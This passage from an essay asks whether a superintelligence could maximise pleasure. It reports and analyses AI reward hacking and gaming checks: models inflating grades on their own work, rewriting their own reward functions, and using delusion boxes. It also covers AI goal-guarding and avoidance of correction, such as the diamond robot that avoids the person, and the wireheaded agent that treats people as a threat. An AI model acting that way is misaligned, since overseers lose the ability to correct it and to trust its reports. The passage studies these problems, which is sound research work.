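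Her brain has had a lifetime to cancel out this advantage and hasn't, which supports Pearce's idea that raising someone's normal level of wellbeing may work better than repeatedly pushing them above it. She also shows that a person can feel almost no anxiety and still hold down a job, raise children and care about other people.

Cameron's condition has drawbacks. She has often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled her own flesh. One of her hips had badly worn out before she knew anything was wrong. She also forgets words and mislays her keys, which may be another effect of anandamide. A machine that looked after her could prevent the burns and check her hips, so these drawbacks matter much more to a person living alone than to people in the machine's care.

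But her case is limited evidence, because she is one person and might have been cheerful with different genes. Her score of zero for depression also doesn't measure joy. Attempts to copy her chemistry in adults have been disappointing. A Pfizer drug that blocks the same enzyme raised anandamide but didn't relieve people's knee pain. Later work on her cells found altered activity in more than a thousand other genes, so anandamide may be only part of the explanation.

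### Would everyone stop working?

Turchin and Denkenberger worry that if pleasure stimulation became good and cheap before any superintelligence took over, people might stop working, having children and looking after themselves, and civilisation could slowly decline. The danger would be greatest if the method spread as pure knowledge, such as instructions for adjusting an implant people already had, and if its harms appeared only after it was popular. They cite an experiment in which most monkeys with nearly unlimited access to cocaine or amphetamines died in less than five days.

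They don't expect extinction, though. Most people know that heroin exists and never try it, and having a variety of pleasures gives people some protection against any single one. Natural selection would also favour people who resisted. These are good reasons to doubt a sudden collapse, but they may apply less to a pleasure with no hangover and no stigma. The authors would welcome a milder kind of stimulation that improved people's moods and left them able to solve problems and care for one another.

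A superintelligence would change the argument because it wouldn't need anybody to work. It could feed people, turn them over to prevent bedsores, and grow children in laboratories if it needed more people. The collapse that Turchin and Denkenberger fear from human stimulation would then barely hinder the machine's goal. Only somebody who values work and raising children for more than the pleasure they bring would still see it as a decline.

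### What a better engineer could fix

Most of these failures come from crude tools. An electrode stimulates whatever is near its tip, and a pill reaches the whole brain. Surgery carries about a 3 per cent risk of bleeding in the brain and a similar risk of infection. A superintelligence could presumably reach individual cells, activating all the hotspots together without affecting the wanting system. It could also remove tolerance, because tolerance is a response of cells that no law of physics requires.

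It's less clear that a human brain can feel the greatest possible pleasure without a break. Cameron's case doesn't settle this, because she is cheerful rather than ecstatic. The tenth chocolate is less pleasant than the first even though it tastes the same, and Berridge and Kringelbach report that activity in one part of the orbitofrontal cortex falls along with the enjoyment. Perhaps pleasure is partly the brain's way of registering that something has improved or met a need. If so, moods might have to fall now and then so that they can rise again, and removing that requirement could mean replacing much of what makes the brain human.

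A drug's effect can also depend on the surroundings. When researchers inject a certain drug into parts of a rat's accumbens, the rat eats eagerly if the room is dark and quiet. In a bright room with loud rock music, the same injection in the same place can make it behave as if a predator were near. So there may be no single part of the brain that reliably produces pleasure when stimulated, and the machine might have to control most of the brain at once.

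Doctors could learn a lot by stimulating a hotspot in patients' brains for a year, turning the current on and off at random without telling them, and asking them several times a day how they felt. If the ratings stayed high and didn't fall sharply when the current stopped, lasting bliss in a human brain would look feasible. If the ratings drifted back to normal at every setting, pluralists could hope that even a pleasure-maximising machine would have to give people good lives. But if digital minds can feel pleasure, that result would give the machine another reason to replace human brains with them.

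## Can pleasure be defined and measured well enough to maximise?

A machine that maximises V can't rely on asking beings how they feel, as doctors could with patients who had an electrode in a hotspot, because it also has to score hens, infants and minds that nobody has built yet. It needs a definition of pleasure that holds for any mind and a way to compare one being's amounts with another's. It also needs a scale with a true zero, because the formula subtracts suffering from pleasure and adds up what remains. If it gets any of this wrong, it will maximise something other than pleasure.

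### Smiles

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard's 2001 article "Super-Intelligent Machines" made an early proposal to train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness would reward them and unhappiness would penalise them. Hibbard described this as giving machines unconditional love for all humans.

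Yudkowsky objected that a machine could satisfy such a recogniser without making anybody happy. In a mailing-list exchange in which Hibbard (2003) defended the idea, Yudkowsky suggested that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the recogniser. By 2006 he had changed the example to molecular pictures of smiley faces covering the galaxy.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory, because the machine would have to be clever enough to control a galaxy and too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky (2006) replied by email that the machine is the code, and nobody gives it that code to review and hand back if the code does the wrong thing. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smileys, so nobody corrects it about them. By the time it can make them, its makers' frowns count for very little compared with the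 smileys.

Yudkowsky's later essay *Magical Categories* explains why training examples don't prevent this. Suppose engineers show a machine photographs of smiles labelled "yes" and photographs of frowns, cats and boats labelled "no". Two rules could fit every label even if only one of them counts a molecular smiley as a smile, so the photographs don't determine which rule the machine learns. People don't apply a single rule either. Someone sorting paintings would probably say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though her face is made of paint.

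Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell the two kinds of face apart, but that ability doesn't determine which kind it will value. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) is more hopeful about today's language models because he thinks they absorb human values along with human knowledge.

Even a perfect concept of a smile wouldn't be enough, because it would allow the permanent grins Bostrom imagined. In 2004 Hibbard suggested using people's agreement to keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!"

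Pleasure is also harder than smiling to teach by example. We can label photographs of smiles because we mostly agree about what a smile is, but nobody knows whether a 20-watt processor feels ecstasy or nothing at all. We therefore couldn't reliably label examples of the kind of mind that the machine's goal would most favour building.

### A feeling, a tone or an attitude

The designers could define pleasure itself instead of relying on outward signs. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sets out the main philosophical theories of pleasure, and a machine would build something different under each.

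According to the distinctive feeling theory, a hot bath, a finished crossword and a piece of cake all contain the same sensation, a little like salt in different dishes. Bramble thinks this sensation can be very faint and comes in tiny bits scattered through an experience, which would explain why we seldom notice it on its own. A machine that accepted this theory would try to isolate the sensation and produce it in large amounts, without the bath, the crossword or the cake.

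Kagan compares pleasure to loudness instead. Every sound is more or less loud, but there is no separate sound of loudness. If pleasure is likewise a quality that experiences have to varying degrees, the machine can't produce it separately from other experiences. It would have to create some experience and make it more pleasant, and it would choose whichever experience took the least computation, perhaps the sight of a plain grey patch. The finding that the rats' hotspots made sugar nicer, but had no visible effect before the sugar arrived, fits this theory slightly better than the previous one.

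According to attitudinal theories, a bath is pleasant because you like the sensation or want it to continue. Bramble says most philosophers of wellbeing prefer theories of this type because pleasant experiences seem to have so little else in common. On these theories, the machine could increase pleasure by changing the attitude and leaving the experience as it is. A mind that heard only a dripping tap would feel intense pleasure if it wanted strongly enough to keep hearing it. In Timothy Schroeder's version, pleasure represents an increase in how well one's desires are satisfied overall. The machine might only need to make minds represent such an increase, even if it satisfied none of their desires.

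A hedonist who chooses the wrong definition of pleasure could end up producing none. A mind that loves its dripping tap may have no pleasure if pleasure is a distinctive feeling, and a vat of isolated sensation that nobody likes contains none if pleasure is a matter of liking.

Suffering is no easier to define. *The Pain Axis* (2026) mentions theories on which pain is a felt quality, a perception of some disturbance in the body, or a command to protect part of the body. Software without a body might be incapable of pain on the last two theories, so a superintelligence that relied on them could overlook a great deal of suffering.

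### A definition for learning machines

Computer scientists have tried to avoid these disputes with a formula. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, consider programs that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. They say that reward corresponds to pleasure, and they define happiness as doing better than expected:

happiness = reward + γ × (new estimate of future reward) − (old estimate)

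Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the paper's example, an airline passenger called Mary gets a free drink just before she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a small reward, but her estimate of future rewards falls so far that her happiness is negative.

Their definition also fits people's tendency to get used to good and bad fortune. But when they tested it on data from 18,420 players of a smartphone gambling game, it predicted how happy the players said they were slightly less well than adding up their rewards did, with average correlations of 0.56 and 0.59 respectively.

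Daswani and Leike define an agent's happiness as how much better things go than it expected. They prove that an agent that fully understands its world has an expected happiness of zero, because on average things go no better than it expects. A machine that maximised happiness in this sense would therefore fill the world with agents that always expect the worst and never learn from being wrong. The definition may be a reasonable account of being cheered up, but few hedonists would want to maximise it. Daswani and Leike also leave open whether their agents consciously feel anything.

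### Comparing one being with another

Their paper also shows why a common scale is so hard to find. If we multiply all of an agent's rewards by a million, or add 5 to each of them, its problem and its best choices stay the same. We therefore can't infer from its behaviour how large its rewards are or where zero is, and whether a life adds to V or subtracts from it depends on where zero is. If the machine equated pleasure with reward, it could multiply everybody's pleasure by a million just by changing a number in a program.

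Their definition of happiness does a little better. Once the agent has adjusted to its new rewards, its happiness has the same sign as before, so we can say whether it is happy or unhappy, but not whether it is happier than another agent. This is a problem for the formula for V, because the machine can't add up the pᵢ(t) unless they are all in the same units.

If two women with the same broken bone both rate their pain at 7 out of 10, a doctor will assume they feel roughly the same, because their brains and injuries are similar and they learned the word "pain" in similar ways. Comparing their pain with a hen's is less reliable, and for a digital mind of an unfamiliar design there may be no basis for comparison.

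The designers could adopt a rule for comparing pleasure between beings. One rule would score any being's best possible moment as 1 and its worst as −1, so a gnat's best moment would count as much as a person's. If a gnat-sized mind needed a thousandth of a watt (an invented figure), the 20 watts that run a human brain could run 20,000 of them, and the machine would fill the universe with happy gnat-sized minds. Another rule would weight each being by the energy its brain uses. This would remove the gnats' advantage, but it would give the machine a reason to build brains that waste energy. Neither rule is based on a discovery about feelings, and the choice between them changes a gnat's value relative to a person's 20,000-fold.

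Even counting pleasures is difficult when a mind can be copied. Hendrycks argues that if an AI makes a thousand identical copies of itself, deleting 999 of them is like shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, because the play survives. That may be right about the AI's identity, but books have no experiences. If each copy of the AI is feeling pleasure, a hedonist who counts each copy's experience separately will conclude that the deletion ended 999 pleasant experiences.

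### Picking the highest score

Suppose the designers settle on a measure of pleasure that is nearly always right. Its rare errors would hardly matter if the machine picked a design for a mind at random. But the machine will pick the design with the highest score, and a design can score very high because the measure greatly overstates its pleasure.

For example, suppose most designs produce between 0 and 10 units of pleasure, with every amount equally likely, and the measure scores them perfectly. One design in 10,000 scores 100 but produces no pleasure. The machine tests some number of designs and builds the one with the highest score.

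| Designs tested | Chance that the winner feels nothing | Winner's average score | Winner's average pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 18.6 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 66.9 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 100.0 | Under 0.001 |

Searching harder helps at first, but then the score keeps rising while the pleasure disappears, even though the measure is still correct for 9,999 out of 10,000 designs. A researcher who tested a hundred designs would probably have found no problem. Heylighen relates such failures to Goodhart's law, the observation that an indicator becomes less reliable the more people use it as a target, as when teachers prepare pupils for an exam instead of teaching them the subject.

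The result depends on the kind of error. If errors follow a bell curve with the same spread as the true differences between designs, then on average half of the winner's lead is error and half is real. The winner will on average fall short of its measured score, but testing more designs will still lead to a better choice. Rare, enormous errors are the dangerous kind, and a superintelligence that can invent designs nobody has thought of seems likely to encounter them.

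A careful machine could guard against false scores by treating the score as evidence of pleasure and not as the goal. If no known mind gets above 10 units, a score of 100 should make it suspicious. But hedonium is supposed to be far happier than any known mind, so a real success would look just as suspicious. The machine would need some independent way to tell a real success from a false score.

### Can language agents feel pleasure?

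Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the theories of pleasure to language agents, programs that add stored memories, goals and plans to a language model. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there.

They argue that such an agent has beliefs and desires on most theories of what those are. Whether it can have pleasant sensations depends on what pleasure is. If pleasure is a distinctive feeling or tone, the agent probably can't have them, because nothing in the software seems to have the right structure. If pleasure depends on desire, the agent might have them, perhaps after a small change to the program. They suggest that after each action the language model could reflect on how far the action had advanced the agent's goals.

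Theories that explain pleasure by desire usually say that a sensation is pleasant if you want it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that wanting to have a certain representation might be enough. If so, the superintelligence could produce pleasure very easily, by running endless agents that want something trivial and keep noting that they have it. But someone can accept that liking makes a sensation pleasant and still insist that there has to be a sensation.

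They also doubt that wellbeing requires consciousness. They imagine a "phenomenal zombie" that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing, then give it one constant experience of a plain white field. The experience doesn't seem to make its satisfied desires or achievements any more valuable, and they think a constant mild pleasure wouldn't either. The argument may trouble a pluralist who thinks only conscious beings can benefit from achievements. But a hedonist doesn't think achievements are good in themselves, so she can say the mild pleasure is the only good thing in the zombie's life.

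### Functional pleasure and pain

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues studied functional wellbeing, their term for behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being that clearly had welfare. They asked language models which experience they preferred in each of many pairs and turned the choices into scores. They also looked at how the models rated their own wellbeing, how cheerful their writing was, and whether they used a stop button to end a conversation.

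These measures agreed more closely in larger models. Ren and colleagues also found a zero point between good and bad experiences, which V requires and reward numbers alone don't provide. According to the Center for AI Safety, positive personal reflection scored +2.30, coding +0.70 and tedious tasks −0.33. Attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules scored −1.63, lower than conversations with a user in crisis, at −1.34.

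*Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) describes a study of 56 AI models. The team ranked the leading ones by happiness in 500 realistic conversations. Grok 4.2 scored highest and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest. In every model family, the smaller model scored as happier than the larger one. A machine that trusted these scores would have some reason to replace large models with small ones.

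Ren and colleagues then tried a small-scale version of what a maximiser would do. They started with random visual noise and adjusted the pixels thousands of times to make a model prefer the image as strongly as possible. The results look like static to people, but models described them as kittens, baby pandas and smiley faces. The team also optimised passages of text, and in contrived tests models chose one of these over saving a human life.

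The team optimised the images only for the models' choices, but the images also raised the models' reports of their own wellbeing and made their writing more cheerful. Ren and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence that the different measures reflect one underlying property, although an input that caused errors throughout the system could have the same effects. The Center for AI Safety itself warns that blindly maximising AI preferences is unlikely to lead to outcomes that people want.

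### What the scores might mean

Developers train models to sound helpful and emotionally appropriate, so a model may express distress at abuse and gratitude for thanks simply because its training rewarded this. Ren replies that models also show habits that probably nobody trained into them, such as preferring a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later. But they could have picked up that habit from human writing. The philosopher Jeff Sebo suggests in Gioino's article that the model may be playing a character, and that what seems good for the character may not be good for the system behind it.

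The answers also depend heavily on the format of the question. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, put the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown and loss of memory, to eight models in five formats. Three models, one of them Claude, gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, only 12.4 per cent of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's would carry over to a new format. Hung estimates that measuring these differences reliably would take about 38 formats. He didn't test Ren's scores, but those also come from choices between described options.

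Other work gives similar reasons for caution. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found that stated preferences matched behaviour only in some models and conditions. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that a change of framing alone could shift models' reports about themselves. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on decisions about money and found that, unlike people in the same kind of task, they rated gains as more intense than equal losses. If the models exaggerate how good gains feel, a machine that fed their ratings into V would count too much pleasure.

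*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) proposes better tests, which check whether several measures of a supposed state agree, whether the state predicts behaviour in new settings, and whether a model retrained to be less frustrated still differs from the original when both see the same conversation. When the researchers repeatedly rejected Gemma 3's answers, the model showed more signs of frustration, and the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. These results suggest that an internal state affects the model's behaviour, but a model could pass all of these tests and still feel nothing.

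*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* also warns that attempts to improve a model's welfare may damage its ability to register whether it is succeeding or failing. Engineers would want to avoid that, but for a machine built only to maximise welfare scores, causing this damage might be the easiest way to raise them.

### A universe that scores well and feels nothing

A hedonist should fear that the machine will replace everyone with systems that score as blissful but feel nothing. The measured total would be very high, but nothing would add to V from then on. A strict negative utilitarian could accept this result because nothing in that universe would suffer. For the hedonist, only counting suffering as pleasure would be worse. Sebo's distinction shows how that could happen, since a system could suffer while playing a cheerful character.

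Heylighen thinks that language models can't feel. He argues that living things have to work to stay alive, and that an animal's sense of good and bad developed to help it do so. For example, a bitter taste makes it spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Language models have no such vulnerability. If he is right, the machine would have to make hedonium from something that can come to harm, which would probably take far more resources. But his account of why animals developed feelings doesn't show that nothing else could have them.

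Hedonists can reply that a superintelligence, which could easily afford a thousand-year delay, would solve the problem of consciousness before it built anything.

This assumes, to begin with, that the machine's goal refers to pleasure itself. If its goal is a fixed measure of pleasure, finding out that the measure is wrong won't change what it does. (It might also tamper with the measure deliberately, which is a separate problem.)

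The reply also assumes there is evidence to find. Suppose the machine replaces a volunteer's brain cells, one at a time, with chips that do exactly the same job. She will still say that chocolate tastes wonderful, whether or not she enjoys it, because the chips send the same signals to her mouth. A superintelligence might think of a better experiment. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suspect that we may never know whether AIs can feel pleasure. If every possible observation fits both answers, it isn't obvious that greater intelligence would help.

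Knowing every fact about a mind may not settle whether it feels pleasure. The machine might find that the mind has a certain sensation but doesn't like it. Whether that sensation counts as pleasure depends on what the designers meant by the word, and they may never have decided.

A machine that was still unsure whether chips can feel pleasure would have to gamble. Suppose that, for a given amount of energy, living brain tissue certainly yields 1 unit of pleasure, while chips have a 40 per cent chance of yielding 50 units and otherwise yield nothing. The chips' expected yield is 20 units, so a machine that maximises expected V will use chips everywhere and accept a 60 per cent chance of a universe without pleasure. The designers could require it to keep a tenth of its energy for living brains. This would guarantee some pleasure, and would reduce total pleasure by just under a tenth if chips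 do feel. But like Bostrom's preserve, this rule would have to be part of the goal from the start.

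## Would the machine keep the goal or cheat it?

Even with a correct definition of pleasure and a reliable way to measure it, the machine might cheat by altering the part of its own computer that records how well it is doing. If it can rearrange a galaxy, it can presumably do this too. Whether it would have any reason to depends on exactly what its goal refers to.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a chess robot that counts its wins in a register, a small piece of memory. If its goal is to make that number as big as possible, it can raise the number directly without playing chess, but if its goal is to win games, a false number doesn't help.

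### Two machines and a counter

A reward maximiser tries to get the highest possible reading on a counter that its designers meant to track pleasure. A pleasure maximiser tries to maximise the pleasure in the world, and uses the counter only to measure it. Suppose, as before, that the world will contain 1,000 units of pleasure if the machine runs the world and 100 if people are left to themselves.

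| What the machine does | Pleasure in the world | Reading on the counter | Pleasure it will then believe exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manages the world for pleasure | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sets the counter to its maximum and stops work | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Makes itself believe everyone is in bliss and stops work | 100 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The reward maximiser will tamper with the counter to get the highest reading, while the pleasure maximiser will keep working because that leads to the most pleasure. The pleasure maximiser could delude itself into believing there was more pleasure, but it knows beforehand that this belief would be false.

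Tomasik (2014) argues that whether a machine keeps its goal or cheats it depends on whether it judges an action by the standards it has before acting or by those it will have afterwards. A machine that aimed to maximise its future estimate of pleasure would choose to delude itself. Designers who want a machine to maximise estimated pleasure therefore need it to use its present estimate of how much pleasure will really result.

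Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) express this as two sums in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the states of the world at successive moments, and R₁, R₂ and R₃ be the scoring rules inside the machine at those moments.

Reward maximiser: R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂) + R₃(s₃) + …

Pleasure maximiser: R₁(s₁) + R₁(s₂) + R₁(s₃) + …

The reward maximiser can raise its total by changing the later rules, R₂ and R₃. The pleasure maximiser scores every future state by its present rule, so changing the later rules gains it nothing directly. If it redefined pleasure to include pebbles, it would then score any pebble beach very highly, but its present rule gives the pebbles no value.

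The AI researcher Daniel Dewey drew a similar distinction in 2011. Critics objected that a pleasure maximiser must also contain hardware that calculates scores, so it could seize that hardware. Dewey answered that the machine uses the calculation to choose between futures and doesn't aim to raise the score itself. A driver similarly uses a map to reach a town and gains nothing by redrawing it. This seems right, but designers still have the harder task of making the goal refer to pleasure itself and not to a sign of it.

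The distinction also counts against a comparison in Roff's *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020), which argues that a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, is akin to a hedonistic utilitarian. Both maximise a single quantity, but a reinforcement learner adds up only its own rewards, which makes it more like an egoist, and those rewards may not be pleasant for anyone.

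### The delusion box

A reward maximiser could also leave the counter alone and falsify the information that reaches it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them, and ask which of four idealised agents would use the box.

A reward-seeking agent that uses the box will have it report the maximum reward at every step. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent expects an average reward of r from honest work. Ring and Orseau show that the agent will use the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1 ÷ (2 − r), and may use it at a lower one. This threshold is about 67 per cent if r is 0.5 and about 91 per cent if r is 0.9.

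A goal-seeking agent will use the box to make it look as if it has reached its goal, and a prediction-seeking agent will use it to produce monotonous inputs that it can always predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent has good reason not to keep using the box, since it can't learn much about the world from inputs it created itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that this may be the best design for a general AI. But it is no use to a hedonist, because it might study suffering as readily as pleasure.

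The goal-seeking agent cheats because Ring and Orseau define its goal by what it observes. If a machine's goal is to *see* everyone happy, a convincing film would satisfy that goal. Hibbard (2013) points out in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the delusion box is precisely analogous to Olds and Milner's rats only for agents with a reward signal. Everitt and colleagues credit Hibbard with the remedy of scoring the machine's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. A machine that taped a picture of a smiling crowd over its camera would still believe there was no crowd, so the picture would not raise its score.

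The remedy works only if the scoring rule interprets the machine's beliefs correctly. The machine must also judge the future by its present way of forming beliefs, or it could still gain by deluding itself. Finally, it must sometimes be able to observe whether it is succeeding. It is doubtful that this last condition holds for pleasure if nothing the machine can observe would show whether a chip feels anything.

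A machine that has cheated could still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also suppose that the world can alter an agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can be sure of the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact. In their simplified case, it therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It needs to falsify only the reward, so it can still see threats coming. Such a superintelligence would have no interest in anyone's pleasure, but it might well regard people as a threat to its counter.

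Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that reward-seeking programs may never get that far, because a program that doesn't model itself can't protect or improve its hardware. If a program wireheads while it is still weak, engineers will notice that it has stopped working and can fix it. The dangerous case is a reward maximiser that does its job until it is strong enough to keep control of its reward counter.

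### What programs do when they can cheat

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested what happens when models grade their own work. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in one sentence. In one version, the model's reward was the grade it gave itself. In another, it graded itself but its reward depended on how good the answer really was. In a third, it gave no grade.

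When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With outside grading, accuracy was about 0.20. Llama's grades for its own work exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. But the gap for summaries was already about 0.55 when the grades didn't affect the reward, so control over the reward accounts for only about 0.37 of it. The accuracy measure was also crude, because it compared each summary's wording with a reference summary and could give a good summary a low score for using different words.

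Mistral got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a program can cheat and still do some of its job. Training made both models more likely to repeat whatever had led to a high reward, and a high grade always led to one, so neither model needed to work out that cheating would increase its reward.

Limiting the reward may not prevent this. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave simple programs three "needs" that grew over time and rewarded them for relieving those needs. The programs also had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They could earn at most 0.75 in total from relieving their needs, and on every layout Metoyer checked, they could earn more by finishing the task. But when they had an action that reset their needs directly, they learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

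The best strategy was to reset the needs once or twice and then finish the task, so the programs were learning badly rather than following their incentives. Most of them still acted almost at random at the end of training. A superintelligence that planned ahead wouldn't make this mistake, though it might pick up bad habits before it could plan that well. In one set of runs, a penalty of 0.1 for each reset was enough for every program to learn the task.

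*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested larger models on something like the delusion box. It used text versions of small grid worlds, including a garden where one square makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.3 based on how the garden looked and 3.4 based on its actual state. The researchers hadn't told it the aim, so it may have used the square without understanding it. When they trained smaller models directly on the reward in several of these worlds, the gap between the reward and what the designers wanted widened.

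To find out what models aim at, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained them on invented documents about what a grader rewards, so that pleasing the grader conflicted with what users or developers wanted. Models increasingly sided with the grader as reinforcement learning went on. In a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit flaws in its rewards, the average shift towards the grader was 86 per cent, up from 33 per cent in the original model. Trying to please a grader is closer to maximising reward than to caring about the task, though it isn't the same as seizing the reward signal.

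Outright tampering seems to be rare. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened less than 1 per cent of the time, and further training against cheating didn't eliminate it. The conditions were artificial, so this might not happen in ordinary training.

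These experiments are evidence that training can produce reward-seekers. They are much weaker evidence about pleasure maximisers, because the programs were not built to judge the future by a fixed goal about the world. A better test would be to give skilled planning programs of both designs the same chance to tamper, and check whether any difference in their behaviour lasted as they became more capable.

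It is also hard to be sure which goal a program has learned. The companion article *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that earned rewards for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run right. A machine that earned rewards for pleasure might learn to make people laugh.

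### Why it would guard its goal

If the designers manage to build a pleasure maximiser, it will have a strong reason to stay one, since giving up its goal would lead to less pleasure. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that almost all advanced systems will protect their goals from modification and their measures of success from corruption.

A pleasure maximiser doesn't need a living thing's drive to maintain itself in order to care about surviving, since it can't produce pleasure if it is switched off. Heylighen doubts that AI will care about surviving, because it lacks that drive.

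Omohundro allows three exceptions. A machine's goal might refer to itself, as when the machine wants the goal stored in its memory to be blank. The machine might delete parts of its goal that it never expects to use, to save space. Or it might add a desire for revenge and show this to its enemies, so they know it will retaliate.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) gives another example involving a threat. A stronger AI captures one that wants only paperclips and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the prisoner refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If the prisoner agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The prisoner changes its goal because that leads to more paperclips. A singleton has no rivals, so it would face such threats only before it took control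 or if it met another civilisation.

An agent that protects its goal also protects any mistakes in it. Everitt and colleagues imagine a robot that is meant to collect diamonds but has a scoring rule that wrongly rewards rocks. A person will correct the rule if the robot passes by, and the robot can also change the rule itself. A robot that maximises reward will change the rule to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collect both. A robot that judges by its present rule, and realises that a corrected rule would change its later behaviour, will avoid the person and collect rocks.

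Everitt and colleagues describe a third design, which also judges by its present rule but plans as if that rule would always guide its actions. Under that assumption, avoiding the person has no advantage, so the machine accepts the correction and collects diamonds. Designers who want to be able to correct a pleasure maximiser might prefer this design, but it would also do nothing to stop a vandal from changing its goal.

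### When "pleasure" no longer fits the facts

The machine will probably learn far more about minds than its designers knew, and its better theory may contain nothing that matches their word "pleasure". *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a machine that knows only classical physics and has to keep a space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. If the machine learns quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now means.

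De Blanc tests one solution on a simple case. A machine thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end, but then discovers that there are five positions. De Blanc's program searches for a translation between the old and new maps that lets each reproduce the other's predictions about where the machine will move and what it will see. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the old corridor matched the ends of the new one, and the new middle position corresponded about equally to the two old middle positions, so the machine should still go to the right-hand end.

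This works because the machine can detect when it is at an end, whichever map it uses, but it can't detect other beings' pleasure in the same way. Neuroscientists have split what people used to call reward into wanting and liking. A hedonist will probably say that she meant liking, but if liking also splits into several processes, she may not be able to say which one she meant. The machine can't choose the interpretation that best serves its goal, because what its goal is depends on which interpretation it chooses. Omohundro's argument gives it a reason to preserve the goal, but no way to tell which new goal counts as the old one.

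De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it would need far too much computation for a large model of the world. A reward maximiser avoids the problem, because learning new physics doesn't change what it receives through its reward channel. Designers must therefore choose between a goal that stays clear but gives the machine a reason to cheat, and one that removes this reason but may become unclear.

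### The machine's own bliss

If the machine can feel, its own pleasure is part of V. It might discover that putting itself into ecstasy produces the most pleasure for the resources used. This wouldn't be wireheading, because the pleasure would be real. One might then expect the machine to abandon everybody else and pursue only its own pleasure.

A machine that devotes itself entirely to feeling pleasure can't repair its power supply or watch for asteroids. Suppose it can give itself 100 units of pleasure a year, with a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that ends everything. The pleasure will last 100 years on average, for an expected total of 10,000 units. If the machine instead gives up 5 units a year to keep part of itself alert, and this reduces the risk to 0.1 per cent, it gets 95 units a year for an average of 1,000 years, or 95,000 units. These numbers are invented, but a pleasure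 maximiser would usually have good reason to make this trade.

Ring and Orseau describe a similar dilemma for the prediction-seeking agent. Looking at the real world could help it survive longer, but would make its predictions less accurate. The pleasure maximiser can more easily divide the work between a caretaker and the minds that feel pleasure. The caretaker would have to do its job well whether or not it was happy, so it might be one of the least happy minds.

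### Copies and successors

A machine that spreads between stars will have to copy itself and build improved versions, and some of these successors might end up with different goals. Suppose each copying has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the goal unnoticed. After a million generations, a line of copies has about a 37 per cent chance of still having the original goal. But if each copy stores the goal in three places and corrects any one that disagrees with the other two, the chance of a change over the same period falls to about three in a million (assuming the errors are independent). Tomasik expects AIs to protect their goals with this kind of error correction.

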